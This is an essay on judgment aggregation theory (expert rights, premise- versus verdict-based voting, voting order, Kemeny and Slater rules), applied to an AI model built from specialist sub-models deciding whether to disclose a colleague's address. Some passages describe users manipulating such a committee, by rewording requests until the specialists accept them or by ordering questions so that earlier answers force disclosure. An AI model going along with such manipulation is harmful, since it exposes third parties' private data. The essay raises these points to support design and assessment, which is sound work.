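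The specialists could instead exchange arguments, with experts deciding which arguments defeat which. Li shows in *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation* that the same conflict arises. Suppose one expert rules that argument A defeats argument B, another rules that C defeats A, and everyone agrees that B defeats C. If A stands, B falls, so C stands and defeats A. If A falls, B stands and C falls, so nothing defeats A and it should stand. Li's result depends on requiring every argument to either stand or fall. A committee that could mark all three as undecided would avoid the contradiction, but it would still have to choose what to do.

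### Vetoes in one direction or both

Dietrich and List show that giving the specialists vetoes instead of the last word doesn't help if the committee has to answer every question and each of two specialists can block both a yes and a no to its question. Such a veto lets a specialist decide the answer. If Lawfulness accepts p and blocks a no, the committee has to answer yes.

The conflict can disappear if the committee leaves some questions open. For example, it could accept only the answers that all its members accept. For the flowers request, it would then reject r without taking a position on p or q. The assistant would refuse, but it couldn't say which condition the request had failed.

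Another solution is a one-sided veto with a fixed default of no. Lawfulness could block a yes to p but not a no, and Harm-avoidance could do the same for q. If the committee answers yes to a question only when every specialist does, it respects both vetoes and the unanimity principle, and it always reaches an answer.

Kretz's test shows that one specialist can even keep full control of its question. The committee could follow Lawfulness on p but accept q only if all three specialists did. If Lawfulness rejected r, it would have to reject p or q, and the committee would reject the same condition. Harm-avoidance could still prevent the committee from accepting q, but its acceptance alone would no longer be enough.

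The direction of the rights matters. If Lawfulness could only insist on a yes to p, and Harm-avoidance only on a yes to q, the flowers request would still produce a contradiction. Fioravanti (2024), in *Expert Classification Aggregation*, finds a similar difference when a committee sorts objects into categories and can't leave any category empty, as when several agents label tasks as high, medium or low priority. No rule can respect every unanimous classification while letting two members each control whether a particular object goes into a particular category, but some rules can if those members have the power only to put their objects into the categories, not to keep them out. Fioravanti notes that one-way rights don't resolve Sen's original paradox.

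### Specialists that defer or stay silent

Dietrich and List also describe ways to avoid the conflict while letting the experts keep the last word. One is for a member to *defer*, adopting each expert's answers on that expert's questions. A single deferring member is enough, because the committee can copy that member's whole judgment set. The set is consistent, matches each expert's answers in that expert's field, and includes everything that all the members accept.

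The designer could easily make Helpfulness defer by giving it the answers of Lawfulness and Harm-avoidance as fixed inputs and asking it to work out the verdict. But in the flowers request, Helpfulness would then accept p, q and r, and the assistant would still hand over the address. Deferral removes the contradiction only because opposition to handing it over is no longer unanimous. If every specialist deferred, they would all favour complying, and the committee would lose its check on expert mistakes. For example, if Harm-avoidance missed a danger that Lawfulness had noticed, Lawfulness would adopt the mistaken answer.

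Deferring to several experts can also make a member inconsistent. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, study this problem in liquid democracy, where voters can delegate different questions to different people. In the request example, the experts' answers to p and q can't conflict. But if Helpfulness had the last word on r, a member that deferred on all three questions could accept p and q while rejecting r. The rights would then be inconsistent even without the unanimity principle. A designer who gives experts the last word on p and q should therefore not also give an expert the last word on r.

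*Agnosticism* requires more restraint than deferral. An agnostic member takes no position that could conflict with anything the experts might consistently say in their own fields. Dietrich and List call the same restraint *tolerance* when the rights protect people's private lives. They show that one agnostic member is enough, provided the experts' rights are consistent with each other and the committee is allowed to leave questions open.

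In the request example, an agnostic Harm-avoidance can reject q and therefore r. If it accepts q, it must leave r open, because r also depends on Lawfulness's answer to p. Helpfulness has no field of its own here, so it can't answer p or q. It can't answer r either, because accepting r could conflict with a no from either expert, and rejecting r could conflict with a yes from both. To let Helpfulness contribute, a designer would have to add a question for it, such as whether the requester needs the address.

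A designer can easily enforce agnosticism in what each specialist reports by giving it a form with only its own question on it, but it's harder to stop the specialist from thinking about the other questions. The harm-avoidance specialist might judge the risk unacceptable partly because it suspects that the disclosure is illegal, and the form wouldn't show this.

The remaining option is to make the experts' domains *disconnected*, so that no question in one expert's field is conditionally dependent on a question in another's. By Theorem 5, the experts can then keep their rights without violating unanimity, whatever the members think. Dietrich and List compare this to people living on separate desert islands and think it is rare in practice.

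A designer can create the same separation by removing r from the agenda. The specialists then answer only p and q, which are independent of each other, and the software works out the verdict. No unanimous answer can conflict with the experts' rights, because nobody asks the specialists whether to comply. In the flowers request, they would still oppose the result if asked. An assessor can look for such cases by putting all three questions to every specialist for a sample of approved requests and counting how many of those requests they would all have refused.

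### Experts against everyone

A designer who keeps a connected agenda and doesn't restrict the specialists' answers has to give up either the experts' rights or the unanimity principle. Dietrich and List consider this choice partly empirical when the questions have correct answers. The choice then depends on how competent the experts and the other members are, and on whether their errors are independent.

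The flowers request shows how much the result depends on the specialists' accuracy in their own fields. Suppose each condition has an even chance of holding before anyone answers, each specialist is right 90% of the time in its own field and 60% of the time outside it, and all errors are independent. After one yes from the expert and two noes from the others, each condition has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that both hold is 0.8², or 64%, so the experts' verdict is probably right even though everyone opposes it. If the experts are right only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 41%, and the unanimous refusal is more likely to be right. Even at 64%, a cautious designer might refuse, since wrongly revealing someone's address can do more damage than failing to deliver flowers.

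This reasoning suits p better than q, because whether a risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment. For liberal rights, Dietrich and List regard the choice as a moral one about how much weight individual liberty deserves. Sen thought unanimity should sometimes give way. One defence of this view is that people's shared preferences may come from a wish to interfere in each other's lives. A rough equivalent in the committee is a refusal based entirely on specialists' doubts about each other's fields.

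The designer could also make the rights conditional, so that experts have the last word unless every specialist opposes the resulting verdict. The assistant would then refuse the flowers request. But to justify the refusal consistently, the committee would have to reject p or q, overruling at least one of the experts. The specialists' unanimous opposition to r doesn't determine which expert to overrule, so the designer would need a further rule.

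## Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Majority voting on every question can make the committee contradict itself, and letting each specialist decide the questions in its specialty can make the committee act against a judgment all its members share. The designer could instead give the specialists equal votes on only some of the questions. The committee would vote either on the reasons, and derive the verdict from them, or on the verdict alone.

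Under the *premise-based procedure*, each specialist reports its answers to p and q, and the committee adopts the majority answer to each. The software then applies the designer's rule to those two answers. In the borrowed-tools request, p and q both pass by two votes to one, so the assistant hands over the address.

Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each specialist considers p and q privately and reports only whether to comply. Two of the three say no, so the assistant refuses, but it has no agreed reason to give the employee.

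Neither procedure can produce a contradiction. Premise voting gives up independence, because the committee's answer to r no longer depends only on the votes on r, while verdict voting removes p and q from the agenda. When the designer's rule joins its conditions with "and", premise voting approves every request that verdict voting approves, and some others. This is because every member of a majority for complying accepts both conditions, so both conditions also pass. If the rule joined its conditions with "or", premise voting would be the stricter procedure.

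### Reasons on the record

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List) describes two demands that favour voting on reasons: that a group be able to justify its actions when challenged, and that its judgments fit together across issues and over time. *Democracy and Argument* (Bovens and Rabinowicz) adds that people can contest a decision more easily if they can question the premises behind it.

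For an assistant, the demand for coherence over time amounts to keeping to precedent. Suppose that another employee asks next week for the same colleague's address, to deliver a work laptop. After a premise vote, the committee already has a position on whether staff may look up addresses, and only the risk is new. If the company's lawyers think that position is wrong, they know which answer to correct. After a verdict vote, the log contains a refusal and no position to carry over. (Reusing old answers has its own cost, since later verdicts may then depend on which request came first.)

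Voting on verdicts can also hide the fact that some members ignore the agreed criteria. Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of professors who should judge a tenure candidate on teaching and research but look only at research. A language model might similarly refuse a request because of the request's tone. Asking for p and q separately doesn't stop members from ignoring the criteria, but it gives an assessor two answers to check against the facts.

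One argument for voting on verdicts is that people often agree on what to do without agreeing why. In one of List's examples, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. If they vote on the reasons, each one fails by two votes to one, and the habitat loses its protection. If they vote on the policy, it passes unanimously, and nobody has to endorse a reason they reject. An assistant with users of many faiths and political views may likewise do better to decline a request without taking an official position on why.

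A more direct argument for verdict voting is that r is the question the assistant acts on. In the tools request, premise voting leads the assistant to hand over someone's address even though two of the three specialists think this is wrong. Verdict voting also removes the reason Lawfulness would have under premise voting to misreport its view of the risk.

### When every specialist objects

With a third condition, premise voting can approve a request that every specialist would refuse. Suppose the assistant should comply only if the requester is entitled to the address (p), the risk is acceptable (q) and the address would serve the requester's purpose (s). An employee asks for a former colleague's address to post a farewell card. The helpfulness specialist finds that the address on file is out of date. The harm-avoidance specialist finds that the colleague once reported a stalker. The lawfulness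 specialist finds that the colleague agreed to let only the payroll department use the address. Each specialist rejects only the condition in its own field, so each condition passes by two votes to one.

| | p: entitled? | q: risk acceptable? | s: useful? | r: comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | yes | yes | no | no |
| Harm-avoidance | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lawfulness | no | yes | yes | no |
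| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three conditions pass two votes to one, so the assistant sends the address. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, calls this the Paretian dilemma, after the Pareto principle that a group should not choose against the unanimous preference of its members. Nehring's example is a negligence case in which each judge finds a different one of three legal requirements unmet.

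The flowers request had a similar outcome, but only because single experts decided p and q. Here equal members decide every question by majority vote. This outcome then requires at least three conditions, because with only two, the majorities would share a member who accepted both conditions and so favoured complying.

In 6 of the 64 profiles where majorities accept all three conditions, every member opposes complying. Dividing the committee by value makes both this pattern and contradictions over two conditions much more common.

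### Should unanimity win?

Nehring thinks the answer depends on whose interests are at stake. Suppose two people are considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One gives the first event a 90% chance and the second 10%, and the other gives the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, just too low to break even. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, which implies a 25% chance of success and makes the investment clearly worthwhile.

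If the two members are investing their own money, Nehring finds a strong case for respecting their shared refusal, since overriding it would be paternalistic. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences don't matter in themselves. Their estimates are only evidence, and the group may reasonably reach a conclusion that neither member holds. Nehring acknowledges that, oddly, either trustee acting alone would be right not to invest.

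A committee of specialists is more like the trustees, because it acts for the user and the people the request affects. Nehring argues that for such a group, unanimity adds nothing if the conditions are independent, meaning that evidence about one has no bearing on the others. The specialists' answers on the conditions already contain everything relevant, so it shouldn't matter whether three objections come from one member or from three.

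A calculation supports this argument but not the approval of the farewell-card request. Suppose that each condition has an even chance of holding beforehand, and that each specialist judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. After two yeses and one no, a condition has a 70% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is 0.7³, or 34%, so the assistant should probably refuse. But the figure would be the same if one specialist had raised all three objections and the other two had favoured complying. The specialists' unanimity therefore doesn't affect the case for refusing, which is that three moderately likely conditions are unlikely to hold together.

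Who objects matters much more if the specialists know their own fields best. Suppose, as in the flowers request, that each is right 90% of the time in its own field and 60% elsewhere. One no from the expert outweighs two yeses from the others, so each condition has only a 20% chance of holding, and the chance that all three hold is 0.8%. Under premise voting, the committee still sends the address, because on every condition the two less reliable specialists outvote the expert.

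### Thresholds that prevent the conflict

The designer could require more votes for a yes. Nehring shows that with K conditions joined by "and", the conflict disappears if each condition needs the support of more than a fraction 1 − 1/K of the members. Fewer than 1/K of the members then reject each condition that passes, so if all K pass, at least one member accepts them all. With three conditions and nine members, each condition needs seven votes. With three members, each condition needs all three votes, so any specialist can block the request.

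Other rules have different thresholds. With an emergency exception, the assistant complies if p holds and either q holds or there is an emergency. This rule forced a dictatorship when the committee had to decide r by an independent vote. If the committee votes only on the conditions and derives r from them, three specialists can use simple majorities and never override a unanimous verdict on r. When majorities accept p and q, at least one specialist accepts both and so favours complying, and the same is true of p and the emergency. When majorities reject both q and the emergency, at least one specialist rejects both and so favours refusing.

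But some simple rules have no safe threshold. Suppose the company requires at least three of four safeguards: a confirmed identity, a stated purpose, a manager's approval and a working access log. Every specialist thinks the log is broken, and each also doubts a different one of the other three safeguards. Each specialist therefore counts only two safeguards and would refuse. If the committee votes on each safeguard separately, a majority accepts all but the log, so the committee counts three and complies.

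Requiring unanimity on each safeguard creates the opposite failure. If every specialist trusts the log but each doubts a different one of the other safeguards, each specialist counts three safeguards and would comply, while the committee counts only one and refuses. Nehring proves that, for this compliance rule, only a dictatorship avoids both failures if the committee decides each condition separately and extra support for a condition never counts against it. The same holds for any compliance rule with five or more conditions, provided that no single condition is necessary or sufficient and that meeting a further condition never turns approval into refusal.

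Problems also arise when the same conditions determine two verdicts. Suppose the assistant complies if p, q and s all hold and alerts a human if none of them does. With three specialists and the same threshold for every condition, a yes must be unanimous to prevent the assistant from complying when every specialist opposes it. A no must also be unanimous, to prevent alerts that every specialist opposes. A two-to-one vote therefore leaves a condition undecided.

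Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, identify when this kind of problem leads to dictatorship. They consider committees that decide each premise separately, answer every question consistently and respect every unanimous answer, on premises and verdicts alike. One member must dictate the answers to the premises if three conditions hold:

- Some minimally inconsistent set of answers contains at least three premises.
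- Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of the premises in it are replaced by their opposites.
- The premises are totally blocked, so that chains of forced answers run from every answer to a premise to every other.

The tools request does not meet the first condition. It has only two premises, so majority votes on p and q never override a unanimous verdict. The farewell-card request meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a no to one premise never forces an answer to another. The designer can therefore still avoid the problem by making a yes harder to reach than a no. Adding the rule about alerting a human makes the answers depend on each other. For example, if p and q fail and there is no alert, s must hold.

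Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, go beyond respect for unanimity and ask when a separate vote on the verdict always matches the verdict implied by votes on the premises. They assume that extra support never hurts an answer. In the tools request, the two always match only under the seven rules derived earlier, in which the answer is yes if everyone in a fixed group says yes, and no otherwise. If neither the verdict nor its opposite is a simple "and" of conditions or their opposites, a guaranteed match requires a dictator.

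Links between the premises make agreement even harder. In Nehring and Puppe's example, a department grades candidates from 1 to 10 on research and teaching and hires anyone whose grades add up to at least 10. Some members give a candidate 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the rest give 6 and 4. If the committee grants only the points that every member grants, it grades the candidate 4 and 4 and rejects someone every member would hire. Specialists would face the same problem if they graded the likelihood and severity of a harm and a rule acted on the total.

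### Who decides what counts as a premise

Premise voting requires someone to decide which questions are premises, and the mathematics doesn't settle this. Dietrich and Mongin allow any set of questions to serve, and they show that the results can be odd. If the specialists vote separately on p, q and r in the tools request, and the committee's position on the designer's rule is derived from those votes, the committee rejects the rule even though all three specialists accept it.

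Even a sensible choice leaves open how finely to divide the questions. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the level of detail can change the result of premise voting. Suppose the employee is entitled to the address if company policy allows the lookup or if the colleague has consented. In the tools request, Harm-avoidance accepts p because of the policy. Suppose also that Helpfulness accepts it because of the colleague's consent, and that Lawfulness accepts neither ground. A vote on p passes by two to one. If the specialists vote on the two grounds instead, with the same judgments, each ground fails by two to one, so p fails and the assistant refuses.

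Splitting a condition whose parts are joined by "and" has the opposite effect. If an acceptable risk must be unlikely and minor, and two specialists reject q for different reasons, a vote on q fails but votes on its two parts both pass. A designer could make the assistant stricter or laxer by rewording the questionnaire, without changing the voting rule or the specialists. An assessor can test for this by splitting and merging conditions on a sample of past requests and counting how many verdicts change.

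Dietrich and List think premise voting works best when some quantities clearly depend on others. In their economic example, deriving GDP from productivity and the workforce seems natural, but taking productivity and GDP as the premises would give a workforce of about 27.4 million instead of the median 26 million. In a complex system such as the climate, it may be unclear which variables should be the premises.

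List would let the choice depend on the purpose of the decision. Suppose three judges would all send a defendant to prison, but each for a different crime. List would have them vote on the crimes, because a court should be able to say what it is punishing. Each crime gets only one vote, so the defendant is acquitted. Now suppose each judge finds a different procedural flaw in a trial, and any one flaw is enough for a retrial. Here List leans towards a direct vote on the retrial, which grants it. The judges' answers follow the same pattern in both cases, and both choices protect the defendant from a serious mistake.

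### Which procedure is right more often

If the questions have correct answers, the designer can also compare how often each procedure finds them. Bovens and Rabinowicz extend Condorcet's jury theorem to do this. In their model, every member has the same chance c of being right on each condition, and all errors are independent, both between members and between conditions. The chance that a majority of three is right on one condition is

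M(c) = c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

With c = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Suppose both conditions hold, so the assistant should comply. Premise voting succeeds if both majorities are right, which happens with probability 0.784² = 0.615. Under verdict voting, a member votes to comply only if it accepts both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three members vote to comply is M(0.49) = 0.485.

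If neither condition holds, premise voting gives the wrong verdict only when the majority is wrong about both conditions, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.216² = 0.953. A single member wrongly accepts both conditions with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so verdict voting is right with probability 1 − M(0.09) = 0.977. The same method gives the figures for the case where only one condition holds.

| | Premise voting is right | Verdict voting is right |
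|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (comply) | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One condition holds (refuse) | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither condition holds (refuse) | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Premise voting is better at granting requests that the assistant should grant, and verdict voting is better at refusing those it should refuse, so their overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests. If each condition holds half the time, the two are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for premise voting and 80.9% for verdict voting. If each holds 80% of the time, premise voting is more accurate, at 69.7% compared with 63.3%.

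Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but a designer may want to weight them differently. When each condition holds 80% of the time, switching from premise voting to verdict voting cuts wrongful approvals from 5.6% of all requests to 3.7%, but it raises wrongful refusals from 24.7% to 33.0%. The switch is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It could easily be that much worse when the request is for a home address, but probably not when it is for an office phone number, so one assistant might reasonably use both procedures. When each condition holds only half the time, the switch is worthwhile even if the two errors are about equally bad.

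List notes that a member who is right on each condition less than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half) accepts two true conditions together less than half the time. Adding such members therefore makes verdict voting worse at granting good requests. With 11 members who are each right on a condition 70% of the time (c = 0.7), the committee grants 85% of the requests that meet both conditions if it votes on premises, and 47% if it votes on verdicts. As the committee grows, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

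Verdict voting does well on bad requests partly because members can refuse correctly by mistake, for example by rejecting the condition that holds and accepting the one that doesn't. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. Premise voting gets both conditions right 61.5% of the time, whichever conditions hold. The chance that a majority of members each get both right is 48.5%. This difference matters if the committee's answers on p and q will be reused. Even premise voting, with members this accurate, records a wrong answer on at least one condition for more than a third of requests.

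### When members sense a problem but can't locate it

The model assumes that members judge the conditions and then work out the verdict, but sometimes the verdict is easier to judge than the conditions. List imagines a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe to fly, which requires every component to work. If one component is faulty, each expert may be likely to notice that something is wrong but unlikely to identify the right component. The objections are then spread across different components, so every component passes its vote and the board approves the launch.

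Suppose a request fails one of three conditions. Each of three specialists notices a problem 80% of the time, blaming the right condition 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Verdict voting refuses the request 90% of the time. Premise voting refuses it only when at least two specialists blame the same condition, which happens 56% of the time. In a very large committee, verdict voting would almost always refuse and premise voting would almost always approve, because fewer than half the members would object to any one condition.

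Manipulative requests may often be like this. A specialist might recognise that a story about borrowed tools is false without knowing whether the lie concerns the requester's identity, purpose or permission. Nehring's argument for ignoring a unanimous verdict also fails here, because the verdicts contain information that the answers on the conditions leave out. List advises voting on whichever questions the members can answer correctly more than half the time.

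### Whether specialists make good jurors

A committee divided by value most obviously violates the assumption of equal competence. Suppose again that Lawfulness is right 90% of the time on p, Harm-avoidance is right 90% of the time on q, and all members are otherwise right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, the procedures perform as follows, compared with letting the expert on each condition decide it.

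| | Premise voting | Verdict voting | Expert decides each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 62.7% | 47.0% | 81.0% |
| One condition holds | 83.5% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Neither condition holds | 95.7% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Expert control does best in every row. Equal votes make sense when members are about equally good at every question, or when nobody knows who is better. If each member is better at questions in its own specialty, an equal vote wastes much of that skill. If the members are copies of one model with different instructions, their accuracy may hardly differ, and the previous table is the better guide.

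The model also assumes that a member's errors on different conditions are unrelated. But a language model that answers both questions after reading one persuasive message may well get both wrong. In the extreme case, each member is right about both conditions 70% of the time and wrong about both otherwise, so the two procedures always agree. When neither condition holds, the committee wrongly complies 21.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for premise voting under the original assumptions, because the second condition no longer provides a separate check. Asking about each condition in a separate run, with only the evidence relevant to it, might restore some of the difference between the procedures.

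Errors that several members share are harder to remove. In their Theorem 4, Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's jury theorem to several linked questions, assuming that members are independent, equally reliable and more likely right than wrong on every yes/no question in every situation. As the committee grows, the majority's answers become almost certain to be true, and therefore consistent with one another. For numerical questions, the theorem concerns the median answer. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. They are least concerned about unequal reliability, since a large committee needs only to be competent on average. The serious problems are that members share evidence and influences, and that some situations mislead nearly everyone.

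Their Theorem 5 allows for both problems. It counts the shared influences as part of the situation, so that the remaining errors are independent, and it lets the members' competence vary from one situation to another. Members need only *tend* to be competent, which means that situations where they have, say, a 70% chance of being right are at least as common as situations where they have a 30% chance, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities that add up to 100%. Larger committees are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty.

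For example, suppose that each specialist is right 70% of the time in four situations out of five and 30% of the time in the fifth. A single specialist is then right 62% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 67% of the time. No committee, however large, can do better than 80%, because adding specialists makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the misleading situations.

People can also create misleading situations deliberately. Someone who wants a colleague's address can keep rewording the request until the specialists accept it, and a wording that fools one specialist may fool others built on the same model. Such requests could become common enough that the specialists no longer tend to be competent. Theorem 5 would then give no reason to expect that adding members will help. To check for this, an assessor needs requests with known answers, including some written to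 deceive the assistant, and a record of how often the specialists are wrong about the same condition at once.

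## Voting order, compromise rules and tie-breaking

Premise voting avoids contradictions because the committee answers p and q first and derives r from those answers. The same method works with the questions in any order. The specialists vote on one question at a time. If the committee's earlier answers already imply an answer, it adopts that one. Otherwise, it follows the majority. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this giving priority to the past. The rule keeps the committee consistent but gives up independence, since the answer to a question can depend on which questions came before it.

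In the tools request, majorities accept p and q and reject r. The committee can follow any two of these majorities but not all three, so it overrides whichever comes last.

| Order of voting | Overridden majority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r or q, p, r | no to r | comply |
| p, r, q or r, p, q | yes to q | refuse because of the risk |
| q, r, p or r, q, p | yes to p | refuse for lack of entitlement |

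Each outcome matches one specialist's complete judgment set: Helpfulness's if r comes last, Harm-avoidance's if q does, and Lawfulness's if p does. The order makes no difference in the 58 of 64 profiles where the majority answers are consistent, but in the other six, choosing the order amounts to choosing which specialist to follow.

No voting order leads to a refusal on both grounds. *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) shows that some order produces a given judgment set exactly when no other consistent set keeps all of its majority answers and adds at least one more. Refusing on both grounds keeps only the majority's no to r, so it is ruled out by refusing on one ground, which keeps that no and one of the majority's other answers.

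### Who controls the order

List proves that the order of the questions can reverse a committee's answer exactly when the answers it would give to the questions separately contradict each other. Any voting method that treats all members equally, applies the same standard to every question and always produces a complete set of answers will make the order matter for some combinations of members' views.

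Whoever sets the order therefore has some power over the result. That would normally be the designer, but in a conversation it could be the user. Suppose the assistant treats its earlier answers as binding. If an employee asks outright for the colleague's address, the committee votes on r and the assistant refuses. A shrewder employee first asks whether staff may look up addresses, then whether the risk is acceptable if someone only wants to return some tools. The committee says yes to both, so the assistant has to comply when the employee then asks for the address.

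### When the order overrides everyone

List gives the example of a three-member government that votes on raising spending on education, health and defence. Each increase has the support of two members. All three members oppose a tax rise but agree that the government can't afford all three increases without one. If they vote on taxes first, the government rules out a tax rise and later has to turn down the last spending increase. If they vote on taxes last, it has to raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

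Nehring and colleagues show that a committee voting in sequence respects every unanimous answer, whatever the order, if and only if no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than three answers. In a set of three, two earlier majorities are needed to force the answer to the remaining question. They share at least one member, who must also accept the forced answer, so it can't contradict a unanimous one. In a set of four, three earlier majorities are needed, and they may have no member in common, so the forced answer may be one that every member rejects.

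The tools request is safe by this test because {p, q, ¬r} has only three answers. The farewell-card request is unsafe because it adds a third condition, that the address would serve its purpose (s). If the committee votes on the three conditions first, it sends an address that every specialist would withhold.

Voting on r first prevents that mistake but allows another. Suppose the specialists answer as they did in the tools request, and all agree that the address would be useful. In the order r, p, q, s, the committee refuses, accepts that the employee is entitled, and accepts the risk. It must then conclude that the address would be useless, so its only reason for refusing is one that every specialist rejects. Nehring and colleagues prove that with three or more conditions joined by "and", every order can override a unanimous answer.

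A designer could avoid this by letting the order depend on the votes and settling the unanimous questions first. The unanimous answers can't conflict with each other, because each specialist holds all of them. But if the remaining questions all split two to one, the designer still has to choose an order for them.

Rankings are easier to protect. The three specialists in the earlier example ranked handing over the address, forwarding the employee's message and refusing. In a variant of that example, the assistant can also ask the colleague for permission, and each specialist ranks this just above refusing.

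| Specialist | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | hand over, forward, ask, refuse |
| Harm-avoidance | forward, ask, refuse, hand over |
| Lawfulness | ask, refuse, hand over, forward |

If the committee first compares refusing with handing over, then handing over with forwarding, then forwarding with asking, the first option in each pair wins. Refusing therefore ranks first, although all three specialists prefer asking the colleague to refusing. Nehring and colleagues show that the committee can avoid such results by comparing one option with all the others, then a second option with all those that remain, and so on.

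This protects unanimous preferences, but the outcome still depends on which option the committee starts with. If it starts with handing over the address, it ends up asking the colleague. If it starts with forwarding the message, it gives the employee the address. If it starts with asking or refusing, it forwards the message. None of these orders ends in refusal, which all the specialists rank below asking.

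### Choosing the questions

Someone who controls which questions the committee answers can have even more influence. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank who wants its three-member board to predict rising prices. Two members don't expect prices to rise, so the chair drops that question and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would raise prices. One of the two doubts only that the economy will grow, and the other doubts only that growth would raise prices. Both propositions therefore pass two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

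To completely stop a chair from influencing the committee's positions by choosing its questions, a designer would need rules under which none of those positions, stated or implied, depends on which questions are chosen. Dietrich shows that if an agenda has more than one question, the only such rules are dictatorships and rules that give the same answers whatever the members think.

A designer might require only that the choice of questions change neither the committee's answer to any question that stays on the agenda nor its position on anything the members all agree about. In the request example, only the seven rules derived earlier meet the first requirement and respect unanimity. One of these rules is to answer yes only when every specialist does. Under that rule, the committee rejects both p and q in the tools request, which implies that neither condition holds. Yet every specialist thinks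 that at least one of them holds, and the committee would have said so if the designer had asked that question instead. Dietrich proves that only a dictatorship meets both requirements on an agenda of three or more questions, unless the questions are steps on a single scale, such as degrees of risk.

### Looking for the closest compromise

A committee can also compare whole judgment sets instead of voting in sequence. For each consistent set, it counts the specialists' answers that differ from that set, then picks the set with the lowest total. Endriss calls this the generalised Kemeny rule, after a method for combining rankings. When the majority answers are consistent, the rule selects them. The counts for the tools request are as follows.

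| Possible answers to p, q, r | Helpfulness | Harm-avoidance | Lawfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule eliminates only the refusal on both grounds. The other three sets, which are the specialists' own, tie for first place, so a tie-breaker determines whether the assistant hands over the address.

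A programmer can easily build in a tie-breaker without noticing. Python's `min` function, for example, returns the first of any items that tie for smallest. If the programmer happened to list the judgment sets in the order of the table, the assistant would comply.

On this agenda, the rule resolves a contradiction by overturning the narrowest majority. With three specialists, contradictory majorities are always two to one, so they tie. With five, a contradiction still always produces a tie, though sometimes the tie affects only the reason for refusing. Seven specialists can produce a clear result. If three accept both conditions, two accept only p and two accept only q, then p and q each pass by five votes to two and r fails by four to three, so the rule overturns the vote on r and the assistant complies.

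### Different measures of disagreement

The designer could try to break the tie by choosing the judgment set that minimizes the largest number of disagreements any one specialist has with it. In the tools request, this rule gives the same three-way tie. It can also overrule a majority whose judgments are consistent. Suppose Helpfulness and Harm-avoidance accept all three propositions and Lawfulness rejects all three. Complying would leave Lawfulness with three disagreements, while refusing on one ground would leave no specialist with more than two. The assistant would therefore refuse, and a tie-breaker would have to pick the ground.

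The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the usual method can count one disagreement twice. Helpfulness and Harm-avoidance disagree about r only because they disagree about q, but the table includes both differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set into the other. By this measure, Helpfulness's set is one step from each of the other two specialists' sets, which are two steps from each other. Complying then has a total distance of 2, refusing on either single ground has 3, and refusing on both has 4, so there is no longer a tie and the assistant complies.

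A small change in weights can also break the tie. Suppose a disagreement about r counts w times as much as one about p or q. The total disagreement is then 2 + 2w for complying and 3 + w for refusing on one ground. The assistant complies if w is below 1 and refuses if it is above 1. The two verdicts tie only when w is 1, as it is in the ordinary count.

Repeating a question has the same effect as giving it more weight. If the questionnaire includes both whether the assistant should comply and whether it should send the address, disagreements about complying count twice and the assistant refuses. If the entitlement question appears twice instead, refusing for lack of entitlement is eliminated, and complying ties with refusing because of the risk.

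Another version of the rule ignores the size of each majority and changes as few majority answers as possible. Endriss calls this the generalised Slater rule. In the request example, changing any one of the three answers resolves the contradiction, so the rule produces a three-way tie however many specialists there are.

On other agendas, the Kemeny and Slater rules can disagree. In one of Endriss's examples, 21 judges all accept a conclusion that any one of three grounds would justify. One judge accepts the first ground, a single claim. Ten accept the second, which has two claims, and the other ten accept the third, which has three. None of these claims has majority support, so the majority answers on them contradict the conclusion. The Slater rule adopts the first ground, which 20 of the 21 judges reject, because this changes only one majority answer. The Kemeny rule adopts the second.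 The example lists the conclusion twice, in different words; if it appeared only once, the Slater rule could just as well reject the conclusion that everyone accepts.

The Kemeny rule is also hard to compute on large agendas. Endriss reports that applying it belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. A version that needs less computation, the average-voter rule, considers only the judgment sets that the members submitted. In the tools request it produces the same tie, because the three tied sets are the ones the members submitted.

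### Sending the contradiction back

When its answers contradict each other, the committee could ask the specialists to reconsider instead of applying a formula. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure that does this. The members vote on each question as it comes up, and someone checks the result against the group's earlier answers. If there is a conflict, the members review the answers involved and decide which to give up. They can revise an earlier answer, whereas sequential voting automatically rejects the latest one.

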